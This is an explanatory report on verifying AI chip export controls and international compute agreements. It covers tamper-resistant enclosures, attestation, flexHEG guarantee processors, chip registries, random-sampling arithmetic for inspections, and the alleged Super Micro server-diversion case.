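# Securing AI chips with inspections, cameras, movement rules and diplomacy

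## What tamper-resistant hardware protects and where it stops

An AI chip is a processor made for training or running large AI models. Governments are interested in these chips because they are easier to control than anything else that goes into a model. As O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, people can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, but chips are physical objects, and a few companies dominate production of the advanced ones. A government can therefore restrict who buys AI chips, and rival states could agree on limits to their use.

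Both kinds of rule are hard to check because somebody else has the chips. An exporting government wants to know that the chips are still with the buyer who ordered them, and a treaty partner wants to know that a rival's data centre is not training a model the treaty forbids. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that major states will hesitate to accept serious limits without credible assurance that their competitors accept them too, and that a neutral party they would all trust to inspect their AI programmes is extremely hard to find.

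One approach is to make the chip itself report or restrict what its operator (the company or state that holds and runs it) does with it. This works as long as the operator cannot open the chip and change it. Nobody has shown that any known protection would hold against a state that has the chips in its own buildings and time to work on them. Most proposals therefore add other measures and rely partly on an inspector, which may be a government, an accredited auditor, a rival state or an international body.

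### Chips, racks and signed statements

Training a large model takes thousands of AI chips working together. A server is a computer that holds several AI chips along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Servers slide into a cabinet called a rack, and a data centre is a building full of racks, with the power supply and cooling they need. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes Nvidia's NVL72 system, in which each server is a flat tray with four AI chips, and fast links join 72 chips across the trays.

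Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 of Nvidia's earlier H100 chips. Over 54 days the run stopped 466 times, and confirmed hardware problems accounted for 78 per cent of the unexpected stops. Because hardware fails so often at this scale, technicians have legitimate reasons to open machines and swap parts, and any scheme for detecting tampering has to allow for these repairs.

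The basic tool for learning about a chip remotely is attestation, in which the chip cryptographically signs a statement of its identity and configuration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how this works on the H100. The manufacturer fuses secret keys into the chip at the factory. When the chip starts up, it checks the signature on its firmware, the low-level code that runs the device. It can then sign a report on its state, and a trusted execution environment (a walled-off area of the server's main processor) verifies the signature.

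A valid signature proves that the signer had the key, but not that the chip is intact. An attacker who extracts the key can sign anything, and one who alters the circuits that produce the report gets a genuine signature on a false statement. An operator can also do the forbidden work outside the scheme. Petrie and Aarne note that software records backed by attestation can show how somebody used the hardware but cannot stop other uses of it.

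Manufacturers did not design today's attestation with a hostile owner in mind. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for heavily defended AI systems, lists the exclusion of physical attacks from commercial threat models among the gaps in current products. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) covered research in which physical attacks weakened the protected areas of current processors. Nvidia's Rubin generation extends encryption and attestation to a whole rack. VentureBeat considers this a meaningful gain for companies running sensitive work on shared machines, provided the attestation claims hold up in production. Those companies have an easier problem than a treaty partner does, because they partly trust the owner of the facility and the treaty partner does not.

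### Enclosures that show tampering and enclosures that react to it

Attestation therefore needs a physical barrier around the hardware. A secure enclosure is a protective casing around a chip, a tray or a rack, and it comes in two main kinds. A tamper-evident enclosure keeps traces of interference that an inspector can find later. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects interference as it happens and responds, for example by permanently disabling the chip or by erasing its secret keys so that it can no longer attest to anything.

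Tamper evidence reveals tampering only when someone inspects the device. If inspectors come every six months, an operator who opens a chip the day after a visit can use it for nearly six months before the next inspection. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence good enough for verifying what an operator has already done, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. A promise about future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, because an operator willing to break the promise openly won't mind leaving traces.

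Tamper-responsive enclosures are harder to build. A typical one surrounds the electronics with a fine conductive mesh. Damage to the mesh changes its electrical properties, which a sensor detects, and a battery keeps the sensor running when the power is off. The enclosure has to respond before the attacker can prevent it, and active sensing can work on the order of milliseconds. A cheaper design uses a physically unclonable function, which derives the secret key from physical irregularities in the enclosure, so that damaging the enclosure destroys the key. This design needs no battery, but generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow against some attacks.

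The designer also has to decide how much hardware to enclose. An enclosure around a single chip forces an attacker to use very fine tools, and the maker can fit it early in the supply chain. An enclosure around a rack is quicker to develop because it needs less adaptation to each type of chip, but one breach exposes dozens of chips, and the larger surface leaves more room for flaws. Repairs are an even bigger problem for a rack, because ideally nobody reopens a sealed enclosure. At Meta's rate of failure, a sealed rack would need spare chips inside it to replace those that fail. An Nvidia B200 also gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure wall must let air, liquid or heat through while keeping tools out.

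Cost is a further limit. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would accept a 1 to 2 per cent increase in the cost of a data centre in typical circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 per cent if the project had support at the highest level.

### The flexHEG design

The most ambitious plan for putting these parts together is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It combines a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small auxiliary computer inside the enclosure that monitors how the operator uses the AI chip. In the stronger versions, all data and instructions pass through an interlock, a point where the guarantee processor can read them.

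The guarantee processor compares the chip's work with a set of rules and signs the result. An operator could use it to prove that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation without disclosing the exact amount or anything else about the model. The processor could also block work that breaks the rules. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that it might have to install an update about every three months, and would stop the chip if it didn't. They want the design to be open source so that rival states can each search it for back doors.

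The claims for flexHEG have become more modest over time. The memo that launched the idea, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), required that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by highly sophisticated tampering, except by ruining the chip. It said that checks on the chip would remove the need for central chip registries, geolocation "or even human inspections". Its backers believed that a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

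Petrie and Aarne write that states can likely compromise the best current enclosures, and that the cost per additional device is hard to estimate. One reason is that physical security favours the attacker more than cryptography does. Another is that vendors rely partly on keeping their defences secret, which leaves outsiders little to judge by. IBM and Private Machines sell enclosures that nobody has publicly broken, but a state that had broken one would be unlikely to announce it. A state that helped design or manufacture an enclosure could also leave a subtle weakness in it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see the most distinctive advantages of these guarantees in international governance, which is also where they would face their strongest attackers.

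The missing cost figure matters because a determined state can probably pay the one-off cost of finding a way in. A large fleet is therefore protected mainly by the money or time needed to repeat the attack on each chip. If, for illustration, a skilled team needed one day per chip, fifty teams would take 320 days to open the 16,000 chips used in the Llama 3 run. At ten minutes per chip, they would need a little over two days of continuous work. Public evidence does not settle which case is closer to the truth.

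### Certification and development in 2026

The nearest thing to an official test is FIPS 140, the US government's standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys. Its highest rating is level 4. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale at that level in April 2025, all from IBM and Private Machines. NIST's *Certificate #4558* gives an overall level 4 to one IBM product, a plug-in card called the 4770. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which validates such devices.)

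That certificate was issued under an older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST set a sunset date of 21 September 2026 for all FIPS 140-2 certificates. New systems could use the certified devices until then, after which the certificates would move to a historical list. This change did not make the IBM card less secure, but a buyer who wants a current certificate now has to look under FIPS 140-3. In May, Utimaco (2026), a security vendor based in Germany, announced a FIPS 140-3 level 3 rating for one of its modules.

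No certificate of this kind covers an AI chip. The level 4 devices are cryptographic coprocessors, and Petrie and Aarne think their defences could work on AI hardware if engineers can adapt them to its shape and heat. Even then, a rating would show only that a product had passed a set of tests, not that it could withstand an attack by a national laboratory.

In April 2026, Ansari classified flexHEG as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use in detail, but it is far from the full design. They had aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimate that protections built into the chip would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace unprotected hardware at the frontier, counting from when a manufacturer starts work in earnest. Parts added to existing chip models might be ready in two to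 four years if they are easy to integrate.

Some people are working on the enclosure alone. jonathan h, recruiting for the start-up TamperSec on the forum LessWrong, says its product protects AI hardware against extremely fine physical modification, though this is the company's own account. Other research tries to avoid relying on the chip at all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that both sides can trust to capture traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later verification.

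Even successful guarantee processors would not cover existing chips, because manufacturers cannot build them into silicon that has already been made. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

### Who would break the protection, and what for

Whether a chip is tamper-proof depends on who is tampering with it. Commercial smugglers make money by moving chips to buyers who aren't allowed to have them. They fear detection, have limited budgets, and have no reason to open a chip unless a location or permission check stops them. Ansari expects commercial actors to look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks before trying a physical attack.

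A covert violator is an operator, whether a company or a state, that breaks the rules and wants to remain undetected. Secrecy limits the project's size. Petrie and Aarne suppose that a company would confide in only a few trusted employees for fear of whistleblowers, although they note that dozens of people at Volkswagen helped make the technical changes that let its cars cheat emissions tests. A state might use hundreds of specialists. Either one has to account for every chip it hides from inspectors, and it can report only a limited number as lost.

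An overt violator, usually a state, breaks the rules openly and accepts the consequences. It can assign thousands of experts to defeating the chips' tamper protections, and it has no reason to hide signs of tampering. A state can also develop a method in secret on a few chips, then use it on the rest the day it abandons the agreement. Estimates of how long the protections would last after an open violation should allow for that head start.

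The violator's goal matters as much. Forbidden training on a large scale requires altering thousands of chips, so *c* is multiplied by thousands, and an inspector has thousands of chances to find something wrong. But Petrie and Aarne point out that a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a model's weights. These are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model. Checking a random sample of chips would probably miss that device, and finding it later would not bring the weights back. Erasing keys at the first sign of intrusion therefore helps most against theft.

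Diversion, the movement of chips to a place or user not authorised to have them, may involve no tampering, since a crate of unopened chips can cross a border with every enclosure intact. O'Gara and colleagues refer to evidence of large-scale diversion to countries under US export controls. An enclosure helps against diversion only indirectly, by protecting another mechanism, such as one that reports the chip's location.

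Researchers disagree about how far a state could scale up physical attacks. Ansari argues that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for a highly capable state, and worries more about a back door inserted during design or manufacture, which every chip in the production run would carry. Petrie and Aarne think that an overt violator might find a flaw and develop a way to exploit it across its whole fleet. They disagree partly because they have different attacks in mind. Laboratory work on individual chips keeps *c* high, but exploiting a flaw in the logic may need no laboratory work after the first chip. An agreement that relied on *c* staying high would therefore be assuming that nobody finds such a flaw.

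### Preventing, detecting and responding

Hardware that cannot keep a state out permanently can still delay it. Against a covert violator, the delay has to last long enough for others to detect the attack and respond. An overt violation needs no detection, so the delay has to cover only the response. For a stolen model, there may be no useful delay at all, so security has to rely almost entirely on prevention.

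Ansari's preferred standard follows this logic, requiring that a state that attacks its own chips leave evidence that somebody can find later. It borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Petrie and Aarne likewise ask only that breaking the rules not be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, and they count on intelligence services, random inspections and whistleblowers to help. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for imperfect checks that made cheating less attractive. That precedent is not encouraging, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing.

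Proposals for international agreements rely heavily on measures outside the chip. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven included on-site inspectors, seven included a registry of chip locations and five included tamper-proof cameras, while only four included verification mechanisms on the chip. They also found that the proposals focus less on undeclared compute, meaning chips or data centres that are unregistered and closed to inspectors. Tamper-resistant enclosures can't help with undeclared chips that were never fitted with them.

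Outside measures have to cover what tamper-resistant hardware does not. A chip registry records individual chips, their owners and their declared locations, so inspectors can draw a random sample from it. On-site inspections let a person examine the hardware directly, and return requests oblige the operator to hand over particular chips for closer examination. Cameras and seals cover the time between visits to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nobody has moved or altered an item since the last check. Rules on moving chips require the operator to account for a chip before it leaves its declared place, so an unexplained absence is itself a violation. Rules on disconnecting chips do the same for a chip that goes silent, sometimes with the help of an operating licence, a time-limited signed permission without which a suitably built chip stops or slows. Diplomatic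 and economic responses, such as sanctions or an end to chip supplies, give the operator a reason to care about being caught. They are most of what is left against an operator that violates the rules openly and has already opened the enclosures.

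## Chip registries and random sampling

A chip registry gives inspectors a complete list of the chips that should be in a data centre. Without it, they can count the chips in the racks but cannot tell whether any are missing. They also need the list to draw a fair random sample.

Aarne and Petrie give three reasons for keeping a chip registry. Inspectors need to know which chips an operator has, and ideally where they are, before they can select some to check for tampering. Governments need to know who controls a chip to hold somebody responsible for its misuse. And somebody has to monitor chips that lack built-in protection, in case an operator gathers enough of them into a powerful cluster.

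The 2024 memo that launched flexHEG predicted that protected chips would make registries unnecessary. According to Aarne and Petrie, every protected chip would then have to be perfectly tamper-proof and disable itself beyond repair if anyone interfered with it. The protection would also have to block forbidden work every time, so that deterrence by punishment was never necessary, and there could be no concern about people breaking the rules on unprotected chips. They think it very unlikely that all these conditions would hold when states first rely on the technology seriously. The millions of unprotected chips already in use rule out the last condition from the start.

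### What a registry records

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that owners register each chip and its location with a central regulator and update the entry whenever the chip is sold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes creating the entry at the factory and also recording the chip's ownership history, its declared use and any transfer between organisations or across borders.

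A full record of transfers is called a chain of custody. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the latest holder in the chain is responsible for a diverted chip, so each company has a reason to vet its customer before selling and to record the sale promptly.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that serial numbers on chips and racks could be forged. They suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and confirming a chip's identity by attestation once it is switched on. A registry would need to store more than the printed number to support that second check.

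A chip registry is also of limited use if a factory can make chips without registering them. Aarne and Petrie would therefore register factories and their machines too, and make everything in the registry subject to random on-site inspection.

| Item in the registry | What inspectors check | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG device | The registered owner still controls it, and it shows no signs of tampering | Keep the protected chips trustworthy |
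| AI chip without flexHEG protection | The registered owner still controls it, and it is not part of a powerful unregistered cluster | Prevent violations on unprotected chips |
| Data centre | It contains no unregistered clusters of AI-relevant chips | Prevent violations on unprotected chips |
| Chip fabrication plant | Its production lines are not making unregistered AI chips | Prevent the creation of unregistered chips |
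| Semiconductor manufacturing equipment | It is at the registered plant, on the registered production line | Prevent the creation of unregistered chips |

The factories are the easiest part to watch because there are so few. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, counted fewer than two dozen plants able to make chips miniaturised enough for efficient AI training. If monitors count the AI chips leaving the production lines, they can compare that total with the registry, and any shortfall in the registry means that chips have gone missing on the way to their owners.

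Ansari rates chip registries as feasible in the near term and compares them to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material. The US government does not yet have the records for one. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, holds licence applications and export filings that list quantities and end users. These show cumulative shipments but not which chips a building holds today. The bureau requires inventory logs only from data centres with a pre-approved status, which must also report twice a year. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* proposes filling this gap by making sellers register each sale of a controlled chip with the bureau and notify it of resales, losses and destroyed chips. Avellar and Grunewald would like such a registry to include re-exports from third countries, but doubt that every foreign government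 would cooperate.

### A census of chips already sold

New chips can be registered at the factory. For chips already in use, Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' sales records and any existing government registries. They expect this census to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold most of the chips, in a limited number of large data centres.

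With the cooperation of five companies, a regulator could account for most of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100s.

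The rest would be harder. Nvidia sells some chips directly to their users and others through server makers and distributors. The distributors usually sell to resellers, many of which are small firms around the world. The manufacturer's records may therefore end several sales before the current owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a significant minority of computing power under "Other", a category for owners other than the large cloud companies, the leading AI developers and Chinese customers.

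Smuggled chips are a worse gap, because the people who hold them have a strong reason to avoid a census. Epoch AI's *Chip Smuggling* adds up allegations of diverted or missing chips worth almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. It treats the total as neither an upper nor a lower bound, partly because most of the allegations remain unproven in court. The world's stock had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so the alleged diversions amount to at most about 2 per cent of it. But 300,000 H100s is nearly nineteen times the number Meta used to train Llama 3, so a census could cover 98 per cent of the world's AI chips and still miss enough for a very large training run.

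Governments could also pressure companies to falsify their records, and Aarne and Petrie concede that a census could not prove that no secret government data centre exists. They hope to reduce the number of unaccounted-for chips until it matters no more than other marginal sources, such as consumer graphics cards, which they would probably exempt from registration. But even a modest stock of old chips could help a violator. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes how an operator could combine registered chips with older unregistered ones and push a training run over a legal threshold without the regulator noticing. Random sampling does not help with unregistered chips, because inspectors can only sample chips that are on the registry.

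### How many chips to inspect

For the chips that are on the list, the inspector has to decide how many to examine. Suppose the operator has altered a share *f* of them, and that an inspection recognises an altered chip with probability *d*. A single random inspection then exposes the operator with probability *f* × *d*, and misses with probability 1 − *f* × *d*. If the inspector examines *s* chips and the draws are independent, the chance that every inspection misses is (1 − *f* × *d*) multiplied by itself *s* times. The chance of at least one detection is therefore:

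P = 1 − (1 − f·d)^s

Reaching 95 per cent confidence takes roughly 3/(*f* × *d*) inspections. The formula assumes the inspector puts each chip back before drawing again. This makes little difference when the sample is a small part of the fleet. When it is a large part, drawing without replacement takes somewhat fewer inspections, because no chip is inspected twice.

Suppose the operator of a fictional data centre has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, so *f* is 1 per cent. If inspections always recognise an altered chip, 299 inspections give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The table shows how this changes when the operator alters fewer chips, assuming that inspections are perfect and no chip is drawn twice in a round.

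| Altered chips out of 100,000 | Chance that 300 inspections find one | Inspections needed for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95 per cent | about 300 |
| 100 | 26 per cent | about 2,950 |
| 10 | 3 per cent | about 26,000 |
| 1 | 0.3 per cent | 95,000 |

Inspectors need a larger sample if they sometimes miss altered chips. If they recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, 300 inspections have about a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 1,000, and it takes 598 to bring the chance back to 95 per cent. If only one chip were altered, inspecting the entire fleet would have only a 50 per cent chance of finding it.

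These numbers hold only if the operator does not know in advance which chips the inspector will choose. A chip that the operator cannot produce must also count against the operator, who could otherwise hide altered chips by claiming to have lost them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests a minimum holding period between receiving and shipping chips, so that a storage site cannot always claim to have just shipped the ones the inspector wants to see.

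### What repeated rounds add

Regular inspections limit how long an alteration can go unnoticed, provided it leaves lasting traces. If the inspector in the fictional data centre examines 100 chips a month, the chance of having found at least one of the 1,000 altered chips is 63 per cent after one month, 87 per cent after two and 95 per cent after three.

Repeating the inspections also reduces the number of chips an operator can alter at a given risk of detection. An operator willing to run a 10 per cent risk could alter about 35 chips before a single round of 300 perfect inspections. With monthly rounds, the operator could alter only about three for the same risk over a year.

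More rounds of inspection do not help if the inspector's tools cannot detect the method of tampering. The formula assumes that each check of a tampered chip has an independent chance *d* of finding the tampering, so a second check may succeed where the first failed. But an operator with an undetectable method will use it on every chip, which makes *d* zero for the whole fleet. If there were an even chance that the operator had such a method, no amount of sampling could raise the overall probability of detection above 50 per cent.

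### Shavit's scheme for catching a training run

Shavit uses sampling to look for chips that took part in a forbidden training run, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. At random moments, the firmware on each chip would save a copy of the model weights in its memory and record a hash, a short digital fingerprint of that copy. An inspector would draw chips from a directory of owners, check their serial numbers, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering with the logging. The operator would then have to supply the training records behind each fingerprint and show that they lead to those weights, so one saved copy from a forbidden run would be enough to expose it.

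The number of chips to sample in each round is:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − g·h)] × (Tm / T), with g = H / (a·T·C) and h = 1 − e^(−r·Tm)

Here *p* is the desired probability of detection, *H* the amount of computation that makes a run large enough to matter, *a* the computation one chip performs per day, *T* the length of the run in days, *C* the number of chips the operator owns, *Tm* the number of days between rounds, and *r* the average number of copies a chip saves per day. (Shavit writes *f* for *r*, but *f* already stands for the share of altered chips above.) The formula has the same structure as the simpler one, with *f* replaced by *g*, the share of the operator's chips that the run needs, and *d* replaced by *h*, the chance that a chip in the run has saved at least one copy. The final factor spreads the inspections over all the rounds during the run.

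Shavit calculates the number of inspections needed for a 90 per cent chance of detection, assuming rounds every 30 days, one saved copy per chip every ten days on average, and chips as fast as the H100. For an operator with 100,000 chips, the number depends almost entirely on the size of the training run. Ten H100s could train a model the size of GPT-3 in a year, and catching them would take about 24,300 inspections a year. That is close to the 26,000 in the fictional data centre, because in both cases the inspector is looking for ten chips among 100,000. A run about 400 times larger would occupy about 4,000 chips for a year, and 60 inspections would be enough to catch it.

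Shavit considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10^25 operations. Detecting such a run anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. This hypothetical fleet has about twice the computing power that Epoch AI counted in January 2026. The number of inspections is proportional to the fleet's total computing power, so a stock of 15 million H100s would need about 116,000 a year.

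Baker reaches a similar order of magnitude from much more extreme assumptions. If a violation required 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, and the world had 2.5 billion chips, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 a year for a 90 per cent chance of detection. Baker estimates that nuclear inspectors already examine about 140,000 items a year and also check 25,000 seals. The number of inspections therefore does not look like the main obstacle.

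Shavit's calculation cautiously assumes that an operator can divide training perfectly among chips running at full speed, which leaves as few chips as possible for an inspector to find. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer would lower the probability of detection by less than 5 per cent, because the inspector would have more rounds in which to find them. But several operators could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, and an international inspector would then have to treat all their chips as one large fleet and take many more samples.

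The rest of the proposal is less certain than its sampling arithmetic. The scheme is designed to catch only runs of at least twice the threshold *H*, because a copy of the model saved before a run passes the threshold doesn't show that the run went over it. The scheme also needs a reliable way to check that training records are genuine. Shavit leaves this as an open problem, and researchers have already fooled an early method of this kind. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and some chips will have to be exempt from the logging until someone can reliably tell that work apart from AI training.

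### Sampling at the factory

Sampling can begin before a chip reaches its owner. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking about one in every 1,000 finished flexHEG devices for extensive testing. Testers would check the device's behaviour, try to set off its self-disabling mechanism and photograph the chip in enough detail to compare it with the approved design. If an attacker had inserted 1,000 compromised devices into production, this sampling would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one.

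The footnote with this calculation wrongly describes 1 − (1 − p)^n, where *p* is the sampling rate and *n* the number of compromised devices, as the probability that none of them enters the sample. The formula gives the probability that at least one does. Aarne and Petrie use it that way, so the 63 per cent is right. For 100 compromised devices, the probability of sampling at least one falls to about 10 per cent.

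The 63 per cent figure holds only if the tests recognise every compromised device in the sample. Aarne and Petrie would allow the more expensive steps, such as detailed imaging, on only some of the sampled devices. If testers imaged one in ten, and only imaging could reveal the flaw, the chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices would also be about 10 per cent. Their plan therefore has other safeguards, including giving each customer a random assortment of devices so that an attacker who had corrupted one batch could not choose to buy it.

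Ansari's main worry is a back door in the chip design. Every chip made to that design would contain it, so testing a larger sample would hardly help. Detection would depend on whether the tester could recognise the flaw.

### Large violations and single chips

Sampling works best against violations that need many chips. An operator who alters thousands of chips for a forbidden training run has little chance of getting past a few hundred good inspections. Running a forbidden model, or adjusting an existing one, can take far fewer chips. Aarne and Petrie note that a handful of compromised chips would allow some such violations, though larger ones would need more. If ten chips in the fictional data centre were altered, a year of monthly rounds of 300 inspections would have about a 30 per cent chance of finding one. That risk might deter a company that fears prosecution, but a state could well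 accept it.

Random sampling is unlikely to catch the theft of a model's weights through a single chip. The same year of monthly sampling rounds would have a less than 4 per cent chance of finding that chip, and the thief may have finished with it long before an inspector selects it.

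## On-site inspections and return requests

The number of chips an inspector has to sample depends on how likely each examination is to expose a violation, which depends on what the inspector is looking for. An inspector may want to check whether a chip is in its declared place, whether it is genuine, whether anyone has altered it, or what it is running. Each question requires a different test, and an operator can pass some tests and fail others. For example, a replica with the right serial number can be in the declared rack, or a genuine, unaltered chip can be training a forbidden model.

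### What a visit can and cannot answer

An on-site inspection is most useful for checking that a chip is in its declared location, but it confirms this only for the day of the visit. The operator could ship the chip abroad the following week. An operator with two data centres might also move the same chips from one to the other and show them to inspectors twice. This requires false serial numbers, so inspectors need a way to identify a chip without relying on its label.

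Inspectors can use attestation to check that a chip is genuine if the chip is switched on. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature. The operator cannot reuse an old answer because the number changes each time. The inspector also has to cut the machine off from outside networks during the test, because otherwise a replica could pass the number to the real chip in another country and relay the reply. A correct answer shows that the chip is genuine unless somebody has extracted the key.

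Alterations are harder to find. Inspectors can examine the enclosure for traces of interference, and a chip whose enclosure has erased its keys will fail the attestation test. But they will miss alterations that leave no trace and flaws introduced before the chip was enclosed. To find such a flaw, a laboratory would have to compare the chip's circuits with the approved design, which normally means removing the chip from its package and stripping it layer by layer, destroying it. Inspectors could do this to a few chips but hardly to a whole sample. If a chip costs $30,000, examining 300 of them this way would destroy $9 million worth of hardware.

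Inspectors learn least about what a chip is running. They can see that it is busy and measure how much power it draws, but permitted and forbidden training may look much the same from outside. The operator can also stop a program before the inspectors reach the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes data-centre inspections among the ways to detect a forbidden training run, but adds that the chips would probably have to keep logs of their activity. With logs of the kind Shavit proposes, an inspector could collect evidence of what a chip was doing weeks earlier.

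### An inspection from start to finish

Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure for checking chips that American companies have sold abroad. Most of it would also work in an agreement between states.

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends the inspectors its export licence, a statement of what it uses the chips for, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks, and records showing when the chips arrived. It also gives the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors compare these documents with records from other sources, such as the carrier's tracking data and the bill of lading, a freight document that describes a shipment and the parties to it. The government's export filings are confidential, so an outside auditor would need special access to them.

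Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks alone as low in effectiveness, because a moderately resourced adversary can forge the documents. Inspectors can still use them to learn what to expect. Even without a list of serial numbers, an inspector may notice that a building is too small for the chips the operator has supposedly installed there.

The inspectors then pick racks and chips at random and tell the operator which ones as late as possible. Avellar and Grunewald would allow both scheduled and unannounced visits, depending on the risk and the company's record. On arrival, the inspectors check the company representatives' identities against the names they received earlier.

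At the racks, the inspectors count the chips, read the serial numbers of those in the sample and compare them with the operator's equipment database. They look for signs that someone has removed or replaced a label. They confirm that the equipment works and, for a stronger check, use attestation to verify the chips' identity. If the chips have secure enclosures, the inspectors also examine those, ideally comparing them with photographs from the factory.

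At ten minutes per chip, a team would need 50 hours, or more than six working days, to check a sample of 300. Shavit allows more time per chip, assuming that one inspector could check 1,000 a year. That is four or five chips per working day, which leaves time for travel and paperwork.

During the visit, the inspectors photograph the equipment, recording the time and place, and take screenshots of the matching inventory entries. Their report lists the chips they checked, any discrepancies, the operator's explanations and the follow-up they recommend. The government stores the evidence in a database and can consult it when the company applies to renew its licence. Inspectors can also talk to staff during a visit. Wasil and colleagues suggest interviewing employees regularly, because a determined violator may try to stop whistleblowers from contacting the authorities.

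### The Super Micro case

An American prosecution shows how badly an inspection that relies on labels can fail. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server manufacturer, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China without the required licences. A Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers as part of the alleged scheme. One of the men has since pleaded guilty, but the details that follow are still the prosecutors' allegations.

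According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Southeast Asian company ordered the servers as though for its own use. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To satisfy Super Micro's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly placed thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposed to be storing the servers. Some were in a rented warehouse for a company audit in August 2025. The defendants allegedly used the replicas again for a US Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded two men preparing the replicas, using a hair dryer to help remove and attach the serial-number stickers.

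Prosecutors also allege that the defendants corrupted the audits. One defendant allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, controlled what auditors could see, and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reported that one auditor was allegedly elsewhere, enjoying entertainment at the buyer's expense, and received photographs and videos of the staged servers instead. Avellar and Grunewald add that a defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

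Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker and former Super Micro contractor, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His sentencing is due in September 2027. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The court has moved Liaw's trial to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026).

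Super Micro is not a defendant. It said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had dismissed some employees after an internal investigation. On 13 November, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said that it was also investigating Super Micro, and complained of limited cooperation. The company replied that it had been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

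If the prosecutors are right, the real servers had already gone, and an inspector could have exposed the scheme by switching on almost any machine in the warehouse. In the sampling formula, the share of false items was close to one, but the chance of recognising one by its label was close to zero, so a larger sample would not have helped. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether equipment works, as well as check labels and credentials.

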